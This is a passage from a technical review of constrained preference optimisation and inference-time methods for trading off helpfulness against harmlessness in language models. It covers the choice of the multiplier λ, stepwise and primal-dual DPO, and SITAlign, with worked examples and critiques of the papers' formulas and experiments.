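1. Sample responses to each prompt from the reference model, and score them with both reward models.
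2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r₁ + λr₂)/β) and divide by the sum of the weights for that prompt. The weighted average of r₂ estimates how harmless π_λ would be.
3. Raise λ if the average is below the threshold, lower it if the average is above, and repeat until λ settles.
4. Label pairs of responses with r₁ + λr₂, and train the model with DPO.

Steps 2 and 3 involve only arithmetic on stored scores. The developer can reuse those scores for another threshold or another β, but each new λ still needs its own training run.

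Huang and colleagues tested this on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B from Safe RLHF, with the reward and cost models from the first Beaver round. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They set the threshold as a margin over the reference model's average safety score and tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4. A negative margin allows the new model to be less safe than the reference model.

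They then trained a model at each resulting λ. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied their constraints. This is good evidence that a developer can reach a chosen score without adjusting λ during training. It is weaker evidence that the models became safer, because they used the same cost model to set λ and to score the results.

The models with a higher λ were safer but less helpful. GPT-4 Turbo, a more independent judge than the cost model, also rated the new models as safer, at any given level of helpfulness, than Beaver-v1 and the models the researchers trained with DPO on a single goal.

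The estimate of λ depended more on the number of responses per prompt than on the number of prompts. It stabilised at about 600 prompts, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for large margins, probably because a small sample often misses the safest responses. If a sample from the three-answer example contained no refusals, reweighting it could not raise its average above 1, so λ would have to rise to make up the difference on other prompts.

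Sampling from the reference model also limits how much the developer can trust the two reward models. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far errors in the safety model can make the new policy fall short of the threshold, but the bound grows as that policy moves away from the reference policy. A strict threshold moves the policy further away, towards responses on which the developer has less data.

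The method also has a version for developers who have preference data but no reward models. It uses DPO to train one model for helpfulness and one for safety, then calculates each reward from how much that model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. This version did slightly worse because those probabilities did not accurately measure the underlying preferences.

### Training in rounds or in steps

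Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, also trains on artificial preferences, but it finds λ by repeatedly training a model for the current λ, measuring that model's average cost and adjusting λ. Huang and colleagues object to the compute this takes, since each adjustment requires training a language model. They also point out that C-DPO doesn't stop λ from becoming negative. If the constraint is slack, a negative λ would reward harm until the cost rose to the threshold, much as ξ-PPO pulls a reward back to an exact target.

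*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* trains for one goal and then the other. This works because the exponential in the optimal policy splits into two factors:

exp( (r₁ + λr₂)/β ) = exp( r₁/β ) · exp( λr₂/β )

The first factor turns the reference policy into π_r, the best policy for helpfulness alone, and the second turns π_r into the constrained optimum. The developer can therefore train for helpfulness with a KL weight of β, then train for safety with π_r as the new reference policy and a KL weight of β/λ. The two steps can use different prompts and different training algorithms.

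The order of training shouldn't matter in theory, but in practice it sometimes did. In tests on Alpaca-7B, training for helpfulness first and safety second made the model much more harmless and slightly less helpful. The researchers measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They used separate prompts because GPT-4 tended to overrate the helpfulness of safe models on dangerous prompts. By these measures, several stepwise models beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

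However, stepwise alignment has no procedure for calculating λ from the threshold, so the researchers tried a range of values and compared the resulting models. To reduce the number of training runs, they also trained one model with a deliberately high λ and averaged its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model. Averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, with a share q for the safer model, would have given exactly the optimal policy for q times the high λ. Averaging the weights only approximates this, so the developer still has to test several mixtures, but it gave a useful range of trade-offs without further training.

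### Primal-dual DPO and its cost thresholds

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, criticise stepwise alignment for assuming that the developer already knows λ. Their method also begins by training π_r for helpfulness. For a given λ, it then trains on pairs in which annotators judged y_s safer than y_h, with this loss:

−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log( π(y_s|x) / π_r(y_s|x) ) − log( π(y_h|x) / π_r(y_h|x) ) ] )

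Du and colleagues write the loss in a longer form that includes the reference policy, but those terms cancel, leaving the same loss as in the second step of stepwise alignment with DPO. Unlike stepwise alignment, primal-dual DPO has a rule for updating λ. In the theoretical version, people repeatedly label the current model's responses as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm converts the share of unsafe labels into a cost. It raises λ if the average cost is above the threshold, lowers it otherwise, and trains again. Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint both approach zero with enough rounds, labels and varied preference data.

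The experiments used two simpler versions on Alpaca-7B. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model with λ = 2 and adjusts λ during 20 more training steps, using an existing cost model in place of human labels. This second version needs new responses from the current model, so it no longer relies on fixed data alone. It took less than an hour on four GPUs.

Du and colleagues ran the adjustable version with four thresholds on the average cost, where a lower threshold is stricter. In the table, harmlessness is the negative of the cost, and the last column gives the helpfulness lost per unit of harmlessness gained, relative to the row above.

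| Cost threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Loss per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 | |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 | 5.42 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 | 3.84 |
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 | 0.43 |

Tightening the threshold made the model more harmless and less helpful at every step, so the two goals conflicted. But the helpfulness lost per unit of harmlessness gained fell as the threshold tightened, whereas in the worked example the loss per unit rose once the easy improvements had run out.

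The middle rows are also surprisingly poor. A developer who answered a random 32 per cent of prompts with the strictest model and the rest with the loosest would get the same average harmlessness as the model trained at a threshold of 1.495 (−3.05), but average helpfulness of −2.80 instead of −9.96. Unless the 1.495 model stayed much closer to the reference policy, it can't be near the best available trade-off.

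The loss of helpfulness also wasn't proportional to the change in the threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.005, from 1.5 to 1.495, reduced helpfulness by 5.71 points, while lowering it by a further 0.095 reduced it by only 2.37. Random variation between short training runs could explain this, and the table has only one result for each threshold. The results support the direction of the trade-off but aren't a reliable estimate of its size.

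Du and colleagues used a threshold of 1.495 in their main experiments because they considered it a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They therefore chose it by trial and error rather than by judging how much harm is acceptable. The scores in the table come from the same test prompts they used to compare their method with others. If they chose the threshold from these scores, the comparison favours their method.

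The thresholds and the harmlessness scores are also on different scales. Training used one cost model to update λ, but the scores in the table come from another, so the table doesn't show whether any model met its threshold. If the first cost model uses the same zero point as the cost models in Safe RLHF, a single response with a cost of 1.495 would have about an 82 per cent chance of being harmful.

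A model trained with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness on the same test, far better on both than the adjustable version at 1.495. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that adjusting λ greatly improved on the model with λ = 2. In the paper's overall comparison, both versions outperformed the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the safety test they did worse than Beaver-v3, which needs much more memory to train.

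### Raising the threshold to cover estimation error

All these methods rely on estimated rewards, so a model can meet the threshold on the estimated score but miss it on the true one. Latham and Moharrami propose raising the threshold by the possible error in r₂, as mentioned in the worked example. They assume a fixed set of response pairs and two sources of preferences, or oracles, one for each reward. With enough data, there is a high probability that the estimated rewards are within ε₁ of the true r₁ and ε₂ of the true r₂ for every response.

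The average estimated harmlessness of π_λ never falls as λ rises, so a one-dimensional search can find λ:

1. Raise the threshold from b to b + ε₂.
2. If the policy with λ = 0 meets the raised threshold, return it.
3. Otherwise, check the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated r₂. If even this policy doesn't exceed the raised threshold, stop without returning a policy.
4. Use that policy's margin to calculate an upper limit R on λ. Repeatedly halve the range from 0 to R, each time keeping the half that contains the solution.
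5. Return the policy at the upper end of the remaining range, which always meets the raised threshold.

The policy's true harmlessness can be at most ε₂ below its estimated harmlessness, so it must average at least b. The price is a larger possible loss in the objective. Apart from terms that shrink as the search continues, the guarantees are:

| Threshold used | Largest violation of b | Largest loss in the objective |
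|---|---|---|
| b | ε₂ | A + Rε₂ |
| b + ε₂ | 0 | A + 2Rε₂ |

Here A is the smaller of 2ε₁ and ε₁²/(2β). R can differ between the rows, because raising the threshold leaves less margin and so increases the limit on λ.

In the three-answer example, with a threshold of 1 and an ε₂ of 0.2, the developer aims for 1.2, which raises λ from 0.77 to 0.93. If the estimates are exactly right, this extra caution is unnecessary. It lowers average helpfulness from 0.74 to 0.64 and the objective from 0.63 to 0.46, while the share of harmful answers falls from 13 to 8 per cent. If the policy in step 3 always refuses, R is about 3, so the guarantee allows the objective to fall by 2Rε₂ = 1.2, much more than the actual loss of 0.17.

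An error in the constrained reward, r₂, weakens the guarantee much more than an equal error in the primary reward, r₁. With β = 1, an error of ε₁ = 0.2 in r₁ adds at most 0.02 to the possible loss, because the objective is nearly flat around its maximum. The same error in r₂ can add as much as 1.2. Both errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving them takes about four times as much data. If labels are expensive, this is a reason to collect more of them for the constrained reward.

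These results depend on strong assumptions. The rewards must be linear functions of known features of the prompt and response, and the algorithm must be able to calculate averages over all possible responses. Calculating those averages is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for unrestricted text. In the experiment with two candidates per prompt, the policy's average helpfulness on about 7,000 test examples was −0.629, above the threshold of −0.647. But Latham and Moharrami measured helpfulness with the estimated reward, so the result can't reveal the kind of error that the raised threshold is meant to cover. The experiment also used a simpler search without the added ε₂.

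### Absolute thresholds and margins

Rankings alone don't determine where a score's zero point lies, so Safe RLHF also trained its cost model on safety labels. In the three-answer example, subtracting 1 from every harmlessness score changes no ranking, but a threshold of 1 then requires an original score of 2, which the model can reach only by always refusing.

The shift can also differ between prompts, because each preference compares two responses to the same prompt. A reward model might score every answer about cooking 3 points too high and every answer about weapons 3 points too low. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the average. If the share of questions about weapons rises, the language model appears to become less safe even if it answers each question the same way as before.

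Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a margin m over the reference model:

E_π[r₂] − E_ref[r₂] ≥ m

Both averages are over the same prompts, so any shift cancels. The size of the margin also has some meaning, because the Bradley–Terry model relates score differences to preferences. If one response scores 2.8 points higher than another for safety, people should judge it safer about 94 per cent of the time.

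However, a margin only measures improvement over the reference model, which may itself be unsafe. Annotators labelled about half of Alpaca-7B's answers in the Safe RLHF evaluation as harmful, so a model could be clearly safer and still give many harmful answers. The same margin over a safer reference model would be stricter, and perhaps impossible to meet.

The other methods state an absolute threshold, so each needs a zero point from another source. C-DPO must get it from its cost model. The theoretical version of primal-dual DPO gets it from safety labels, as Safe RLHF does, but the primal-dual DPO experiments used the zero of an existing cost model and then moved the threshold to 1.495. Stepwise alignment states a threshold but never uses it in training, since both steps need only rankings and a value for λ. In its experiments, the researchers selected models by their win rates against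 the original model, which is closer to a margin than to an absolute standard.

Latham and Moharrami say that an absolute threshold must use the same calibrated scale as the reward, and that a margin is a different constraint. Their experiment in effect used a margin, because they set the threshold between the reference policy's average score and the highest attainable average. Adding a constant to every score would move all three by the same amount.

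## SITAlign: holding a threshold while text is generated

Constrained preference optimisation needs another training run for every new λ. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues avoid retraining by enforcing the threshold while the model generates its answer, which leaves its weights unchanged. They call the approach satisficing alignment and the method SITAlign.

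SITAlign applies the threshold during generation because acceptable thresholds vary between users, contexts and tasks. A children's tutoring service and a team of security researchers might want different levels of harmlessness from the same model. A developer can change the threshold from one prompt to the next, but each response takes far more computation to generate.

### Choosing the next token

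A language model gives a probability to every possible next token z, based on the prompt and the response so far. Together, the prompt and the partial response are the state s. Let Q₁(s, z) be the primary reward that the finished response would get on average if z came next, and let Q₂(s, z) be the same for the secondary reward. At each token, SITAlign tries to solve this problem:

maximise over π:  E[Q₁(s, z)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_BL)

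subject to:  E[Q₂(s, z)] ≥ b

Here π covers only the next token, and π_BL is a baseline model that has already been through alignment training. The problem has the same form as the general one, with tokens in place of whole responses, so its solution has the same form too. The algorithm repeats these steps until the response is complete:

1. Draw ten candidate tokens from the baseline model.
2. Complete the response after each candidate, and score the completions with both reward models to estimate Q₁ and Q₂.
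3. Compute λ from these estimates.
4. Multiply each candidate's baseline probability by exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Draw the next token from these new probabilities and add it to the response.

Suppose the three answers in the worked example begin with "First", "Generally" and "Sorry", and the baseline model finds these openings equally likely. If each opening determines the rest of the answer, choosing the first token is the same as choosing among the three answers. With a threshold of 1 and the correct λ, the response begins with "First", which leads to the harmful answer, 13 per cent of the time.

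The paper uses the name "target reward" for two different rewards. In the printed algorithm it means r₁, the reward being maximised, but in the experiments it means the reward with the threshold, and the maximised one is called the "baseline reward". A programmer who applied the experiments' labels to the algorithm would maximise harmlessness and put the threshold on helpfulness.

The paper also changes the reference policy. It first states the problem with a penalty for departing from the unaligned model, but its algorithm starts from the baseline model, which already favours the primary reward in the experiments. Helpfulness therefore counts twice, in the starting probabilities and in Q₁. If the baseline in the three-answer example were the best policy for helpfulness alone, a threshold of 1 would need a λ of 1.27 instead of 0.77.

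### Estimating how the response will end

Reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. SITAlign avoids scoring unfinished responses by using Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024). To evaluate a candidate token, Transfer Q* adds it to the response, has an aligned model write the rest, and scores the completed response.

A token's value depends on what follows it, so it matters which model writes the completions. An earlier method, controlled decoding, estimated that value from the unaligned model, but a good opening can look poor if a weak model finishes the answer. In three tests with models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q*'s answers as good as or better than those from an approximate version of controlled decoding 65 to 67 per cent of the time. Each test used only one reward, so the results don't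 show how well the estimates work with a threshold.

If the available model was trained on a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues correct for the mismatch by weighting its completions. A completion gets more weight if a model trained on the intended reward would have been more likely to generate it. They call this indirect transfer and call the uncorrected version direct transfer.

With two rewards, the direct version of SITAlign has a further problem, because it estimates helpfulness from a helpful model's completion and harmlessness from a harmless model's. After the word "Generally", the helpful model might give detailed instructions and the harmless model a safety warning. The token then scores high on both rewards, although no single continuation would earn both scores. The policy that writes the rest of the response is a compromise between the two models, so both estimates can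 be too optimistic.

The estimates are also noisy because the published Transfer Q* algorithm draws only one completion for each candidate. Suppose all ten candidates are equally safe on average, but their single completions get different harmlessness scores by chance. SITAlign would favour the candidates with high-scoring completions until the weighted average reached the threshold. It would then discard those completions and generate a new continuation, which would be no safer on average. Drawing more completions per candidate would reduce this problem but require more compute.

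That is already a lot of computation. For a response of 100 tokens, the completions after one candidate at each position add up to 4,950 tokens. With ten candidates, the total is 49,500 tokens, and it doubles if each reward has its own baseline model. Choosing the best of ten complete responses (best-of-N sampling) would take only 1,000 tokens. SITAlign's computation also grows with the square of the response length. Responses in the paper can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and one of that length would need about 21 million tokens of completions with ten candidates. Running the completions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

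In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) criticise Transfer Q* for needing this much computation. They train a reward model that scores each next token directly, so generating a token takes only one pass through the language model and one through the reward model. Their method combines several rewards with weights that a user can change at any time, but it has no thresholds.

### Estimating λ in one step

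The correct λ minimises the dual function D(λ), which Huang and colleagues minimise before training. Chehade and colleagues consider that an iterative search for this minimum takes too much computation to run at every token. They instead use a quadratic approximation of D(λ) around λ = 0 and calculate its minimum directly from a formula.

The approximation needs the curve's slope and curvature at zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive both for a constraint on cost. For a reward with a minimum level, the slope is E₀[Q₂] − b and the curvature is Var₀(Q₂)/β, where the subscript 0 means that the average and variance are under the best policy without the constraint. The lowest point of the quadratic is therefore at

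λ = β · (b − E₀[Q₂]) / Var₀(Q₂),

or at zero if this is negative. In numerical optimisation, this is one step of Newton's method. It divides the shortfall in harmlessness by the rate at which harmlessness initially rises with λ.

A slack constraint gives exactly the right answer, λ = 0. For a binding one, the result is exact only if harmlessness keeps rising at its initial rate. In the three-answer example, the unconstrained policy has an average r₂ of −0.91 and a variance of 2.45, which gives these results:

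| Threshold | Exact λ | λ after one step | E[r₂] reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| 1.9 | 3.20 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

At a threshold of 0, the step overshoots slightly and lowers helpfulness to 1.15, although 1.20 was attainable. At a threshold of 1, it is almost exact. At 1.5, it falls short by 0.24, and the share of harmful answers is 7 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

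The one-step formula falls short at tight thresholds because the variance shrinks as λ rises and the policy concentrates on the safest answers. At a threshold of 1.5, the variance has dropped from 2.45 to about 0.5. Each further increase in λ then has much less effect, but the formula still assumes the original rate. The estimated λ rises by only 0.41 per unit of threshold, while the exact λ grows without limit as the threshold approaches 2. With the estimated λ, even a threshold of 2 would produce an average of only 1.43.

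A developer who wanted an average of 1.5 would have to enter a threshold of 2.31, which is higher than the score of any answer in the example. The formula also returns an ordinary value of λ even when the threshold is impossible to meet, so the developer can't detect the problem from λ. The threshold is therefore best understood as a control that makes the model more or less cautious, and developers need to test it against actual responses before they can treat it as a minimum.

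The approximation may not be necessary. Once SITAlign has scored the completions, finding λ for one threshold requires only arithmetic on ten pairs of numbers. In the example with a threshold of 1.5, repeating the step twice gives 1.22 and then 1.31, the correct value. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a similar search, which solves a different threshold equation at every token by repeatedly halving an interval. The search added about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response, while the underlying decoding method took about 14 seconds per response. In SITAlign, which also generates the completions, the search would probably be an even smaller share of the running time.

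### The formula as printed

The paper's formula for λ differs from the step above. The derivation in its appendix correctly reaches the function to minimise, β log Z(λ) − λb, where Z is the average of exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β) over the baseline's tokens. But its quadratic approximation then replaces β log Z with Z. For one secondary reward, the printed result amounts to

λ = (b − E[Q₂]/β) / (E[Q₂²]/β²),

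or zero if this is negative, with both averages over the baseline model's tokens.

This changes the answer in three ways. The denominator contains the average square of Q₂ instead of its variance. The derivation also sets Z to 1 at the starting point, which is generally true only if the primary reward, helpfulness, has no weight there, so the formula ignores its effect. Finally, unless β is 1, the formula compares the threshold with a rescaled average. The experiments set the paper's "decoding alignment parameter" to 1, and if that parameter is β, the third change disappears.

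The first two remain. In the three-answer example, the reference policy averages 0.33 for harmlessness, so a threshold of 0 is slack under the printed formula, which gives λ = 0. The resulting policy averages −0.91. With a threshold of 1.5, the formula gives λ = 0.39, and the policy averages 0.16.

Using the average square also makes λ depend on where zero falls on the scoring scale. Suppose ten equally helpful candidates have harmlessness scores that average −15 with a variance of 4, and the threshold is −12, a value from the paper's experiments. The correct step gives 3/4, or 0.75. The printed formula gives 3/229, or about 0.013, which would raise average harmlessness by only about 0.05. Adding 15 to every score and to the threshold wouldn't change the problem, but it would raise the printed formula's answer to 0.75.

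The mistake may be only in the write-up, and the code may compute λ correctly. The paper reports no values of λ from its experiments, so readers can't check this. If the code follows the printed formula, the threshold would have had very little influence when the reward model gave large negative scores.

### A threshold at every token

Safe RLHF and the methods that compute λ before training constrain one average over all prompts. SITAlign applies its threshold to each prompt separately, and again at every token of the response, so extra harmlessness on one prompt can't make up for a shortfall on another.

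In the earlier example with equal numbers of risky and mild prompts, an overall threshold of 0 was slack. Applying that threshold to each prompt does not affect the mild prompts but reduces helpfulness on the risky ones from 1.58 to 1.20, so the average falls from 1.58 to 1.39. Any policy that meets the threshold on every prompt also meets it on average, so the per-prompt rule can never allow a higher objective. For safety, many developers would accept that loss, since the user with the risky prompt gains nothing from other users' harmless answers.

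λ also changes within a response. At the start, a dangerous answer and a safe one may both be possible, so the constraint binds. Once the response has taken a safe direction, every likely continuation may clear the threshold. λ then drops to zero, and SITAlign concentrates on helpfulness. If a later candidate would lead somewhere harmful, λ can rise again. The score covers the whole response, including the words already written, so SITAlign doesn't have the warehouse robot's problem of forgetting past damage.

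As with the risky and mild prompts, no fixed weight can reproduce this behaviour, because the right λ keeps changing. Chittepu and colleagues more simply use one λ for all prompts. They compute it in advance from sample responses, much as Huang and colleagues do, and then use r₁ + λr₂ as the score in an existing decoding method. This λ corresponds to the exact solution for the average constraint when the method chooses among complete responses, but they describe it as only a heuristic for token-by-token methods. Best-of-N sampling performed best among the inference-time methods they tested, which suggests that evaluating every token may not be worth the extra computation when an average constraint is enough.

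SITAlign's threshold is still weaker than a limit on each response, because it applies to an average over possible next tokens. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 1, the response can still begin with "First". After that word, every continuation scores −2, so no choice of tokens can meet the threshold, whatever the value of λ. If a response became harmful more gradually, SITAlign would have more chances to choose safer tokens.

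The one-step formula can set λ too high in such a state. If the remaining candidates' scores average −2 with a variance of 0.01, the formula divides a shortfall of 3 by 0.01 and returns a λ of 300. SITAlign would then give up large amounts of helpfulness for tiny gains in harmlessness, some of which may be noise in the completions.

Applying the threshold to each prompt also makes the reward model's zero point more important. Errors that differ between topics can no longer cancel in an average, so in the earlier example the same threshold would be too strict for questions about weapons and too lenient for questions about cooking.

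### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* bound how far SITAlign can fall short of the optimum. Both measure the shortfall in the Lagrangian L(π, λ), which is the objective plus λ times the margin over the threshold.

The first theorem assumes that SITAlign knows the correct multiplier λ*. If π* is the optimal policy and π_S is SITAlign's, then

L(π*, λ*) − L(π_S, λ*) ≤ α · D_KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref) − β · h.

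Here ρ* and ρ_ref are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the unaligned model assign to complete responses, and α is the weight on the KL penalty in the baseline models' training. The term h adds up how far SITAlign departs from the baseline model at each token, so it is never negative. The bound is therefore small if the baseline models were trained with a weak KL penalty, or if the optimal policy is close to the unaligned model.

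The proof comes from the Transfer Q* paper, where it relies on the baseline model being the best policy for its reward under its own KL penalty. The optimal policy can then beat the baseline by at most α times its divergence from the unaligned model. In SITAlign, the reward is r₁ + λ*r₂, but each baseline model is trained on a single reward. The proof doesn't show that the argument still holds in this case, so the theorem is convincing only for a baseline trained on r₁ + λ*r₂.

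A second part of the theorem limits how far SITAlign can move from the unaligned model:

D_KL(ρ_S ‖ ρ_ref) ≤ (1/α + T/β) · Λ · r_max

T is the number of tokens, Λ is the largest possible size of the multipliers, and r_max is the highest possible reward. The appendix proof has 1/(βT) where the theorem has T/β, but the original Transfer Q* result supports the theorem's version. The bound assumes rewards are never negative, while the harmlessness scores in the experiments run from −36 to 0. Adding 36 to the scores and the threshold fixes this without changing the problem. With α, β and Λ all equal to 1, the bound for a 100-token response is then 3,636. This bound is very loose, since the largest KL penalty in the worked example was 1.10.

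The second theorem covers the error from estimating λ. If λ_S is SITAlign's estimate, then

L(π_S, λ*) − L(π_S, λ_S) ≤ Λ · (β · L_log · L_Z + b_max).

L_Z is the fastest rate at which Z can change with λ, L_log is the fastest rate at which log Z can change with Z, and b_max is the largest threshold. For negative thresholds, b_max should be the largest absolute value, or the bound would be too small. The bound grows with both the multiplier and the threshold, so it is weakest for constraints with a large λ. It is also not specific to the quadratic approximation, because the proof only uses the fact that the estimate and the correct λ differ by at most Λ. That would also be true if SITAlign always set λ to zero.

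Neither theorem limits how far the policy can miss the threshold. In the Lagrangian, extra helpfulness can compensate for missing harmlessness, so a policy's Lagrangian can be close to the optimum even when the policy misses the threshold by a larger amount. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 1.5, the policy from the one-step estimate has a Lagrangian 0.04 below the optimum at the correct λ, but its average harmlessness is 0.24 below the threshold.

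## SITAlign's results: what the threshold did to helpfulness

SITAlign's theorems don't guarantee that it meets its threshold, so any evidence that it does must come from experiments. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports experiments on models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. It compares SITAlign with a method that gives each goal a weight, and also tests the effect of raising the threshold.

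### Choosing a threshold of −12

Chehade and colleagues first looked for the harmlessness score above which a response is usually acceptable. They used Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, to answer test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and scored the answers with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins, put 20 responses in each, and asked GPT-4 which responses were harmless. The share it judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90 per cent for responses that scored −12 or higher.

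Only two of the six bins lie above −12, so the 90 per cent figure is based on about 40 responses. If GPT-4 judged 37 of them harmless, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 80 to 97 per cent. Even if the figure is accurate, up to a tenth of the responses with acceptable scores are harmful.

The figure also applies to single responses, while SITAlign constrains an average, so a policy that barely meets the threshold could give harmful responses much more than 10 per cent of the time.

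Another problem is that the score came from a Skywork reward model, which is a general preference model, whereas Safe RLHF trained its cost model on separate safety labels. Part of the difference between a response scored −20 and one scored −10 may therefore be ordinary quality. A threshold on such a score can reject a clumsy but harmless answer and accept a fluent but somewhat harmful one.

Chehade and colleagues say that finding a threshold for a given reward model is not particularly hard, and that human feedback could refine it. The procedure needs only about 120 judgements, but a developer would have to repeat it for each new reward model, and it can't show whether 90 per cent harmless is good enough.

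### Three tasks with the same requirement

The main experiments cover three pairs of rewards:

| Prompts | Model | Primary reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Zephyr-7B-β | helpfulness | harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | helpfulness | humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | summary quality | faithfulness |

In every task, SITAlign had to reach a win-tie rate of 50 per cent on the secondary reward, meaning that its response had to score at least as high as the baseline model's on half of the prompts. GPT-4 scored both responses from 1 to 10. The thresholds that produced the 50 per cent rate were −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour.

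The threshold of −12 has two justifications. Most responses above it are harmless, and it makes SITAlign win or tie half the time. The second justification sets a weak requirement, because ties count towards it. If 30 per cent of the comparisons are ties, SITAlign can meet it with 20 per cent wins and 50 per cent losses, which would make it less harmless than its baseline.

The win-tie rate measures safety relative to a baseline, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't correspond to any fixed level of safety. The baseline here was a model aligned to helpfulness, and it wasn't especially safe. When asked what tools one would need to dismember a body, it gave a rambling answer about murder cases. A 50 per cent rate against a safer model would be a stricter requirement.

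### Multi-objective decoding

SITAlign's main competitor was multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, designed for users who want to change the balance between goals without retraining. MOD needs one model aligned to each goal. At every token, it combines their probabilities:

π(z|s) ∝ π_help(z|s)^(1−w) · π_harmless(z|s)^w

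Here w is the weight on harmlessness. The rule follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If each model is optimal for its own reward under the same KL penalty, combining their probabilities for whole responses gives

π_ref(y|x) · exp( ((1−w)r₁ + wr₂) / β ),

up to a constant for each prompt, which is the best policy for the weighted sum. Working token by token only approximates this, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce quality.

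MOD is closer to a threshold method than the contrast in the SITAlign paper suggests. Shi and colleagues derive MOD's rule by looking for the response that is most probable under the reference policy among those whose weighted reward reaches some level. The user sets the weights, though, and never sees that level.

In the MOD paper's own tests on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, MOD clearly beat a method that averages the weights of the separate models. When balancing harmlessness and humour, it did worse than PPO training on the weighted sum, which takes much more compute. A method that beats MOD may therefore still do worse than the best available weighted-sum method.

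### More helpful than MOD, but less harmless

SITAlign had a higher win-tie rate than MOD on the primary reward in all three tasks. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports a gain in helpfulness of 22.3 per cent when the secondary reward was harmlessness, and about 10 per cent when it was humour. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If MOD's rate had been 50 per cent, a gain of 22.3 per cent would put SITAlign's rate at about 72 per cent on the first reading and 61 per cent on the second.

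MOD had the higher win-tie rates on the secondary rewards. Chehade and colleagues conclude that a threshold works better than simply maximising the rewards. Their example is the question about dismembering a body. MOD's refusal was four short sentences long. SITAlign also refused, but added that the information was illegal and suggested a funeral director or medical examiner for lawful disposal of remains. SITAlign's answer is better, but the researchers chose the example.

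The paper also compares SITAlign with decoding for a single reward, using ARGS, which scores unfinished responses with a reward model built for complete ones. When guided by harmlessness alone, ARGS answered the same question with "I don't know. NO! NO! Why?" This answer may have more to do with ARGS than with maximising harmlessness, since Chittepu and colleagues found that ARGS made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model less helpful than it was before any alignment.

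### Raising the threshold

Chehade and colleagues also ran SITAlign with several thresholds on harmlessness and humour. As the threshold rose, the win-tie rate for helpfulness fell, while the rate for the secondary reward rose slightly and then levelled off.

The fall in helpfulness is expected when the threshold is binding and the two rewards conflict. It is the paper's most direct evidence of how much the threshold reduces helpfulness, because the model and decoding method stay the same, whereas the comparison with MOD changes both the decoding method and the balance between the rewards.

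Chehade and colleagues take the levelling off as evidence that reaching a threshold is enough. One can explain it in other ways:

- SITAlign chooses among ten candidate tokens from a helpful model. Once it strongly favours the safest of them, a higher threshold can't make the response much safer.
- The one-step estimate of λ is too low when the threshold is tight, so raising the threshold further has little effect.
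- A win-tie rate measures how often SITAlign at least matches the baseline, so a response that was already winning can become much safer without changing the rate.

If the first explanation is right, the developer should stop raising the threshold, since helpfulness keeps falling for little benefit. If the second is right, a better estimate of λ could still make the model safer. If the third is right, the model did become safer, but the measurement didn't detect it.

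Diminishing returns are no reason to prefer a threshold over a weight, because raising the weight on harmlessness in MOD would eventually reach the same limit, and a developer could stop there too. The experiment supports demanding a moderate amount of harmlessness with either method.

### Two points on the same curve

A method that is more helpful and less harmless than another may simply be at a different point on the same trade-off curve. In the worked example, the policy for a threshold of 0 is far more helpful and far less harmless than the one for a threshold of 1.5, although both are optimal.

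MOD can produce the same illusion. The table applies it to the three answers, with β = 1 and probabilities for whole responses:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| MOD, w = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| MOD, w = 0.23 | 1.19 | 0.00 |

The threshold seems to raise helpfulness by almost two thirds compared with MOD with equal weights. The gap nearly disappears when MOD's weights are chosen to give the same harmlessness. The remaining 0.01 arises because MOD's weights add up to 1, so lowering the weight on helpfulness also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

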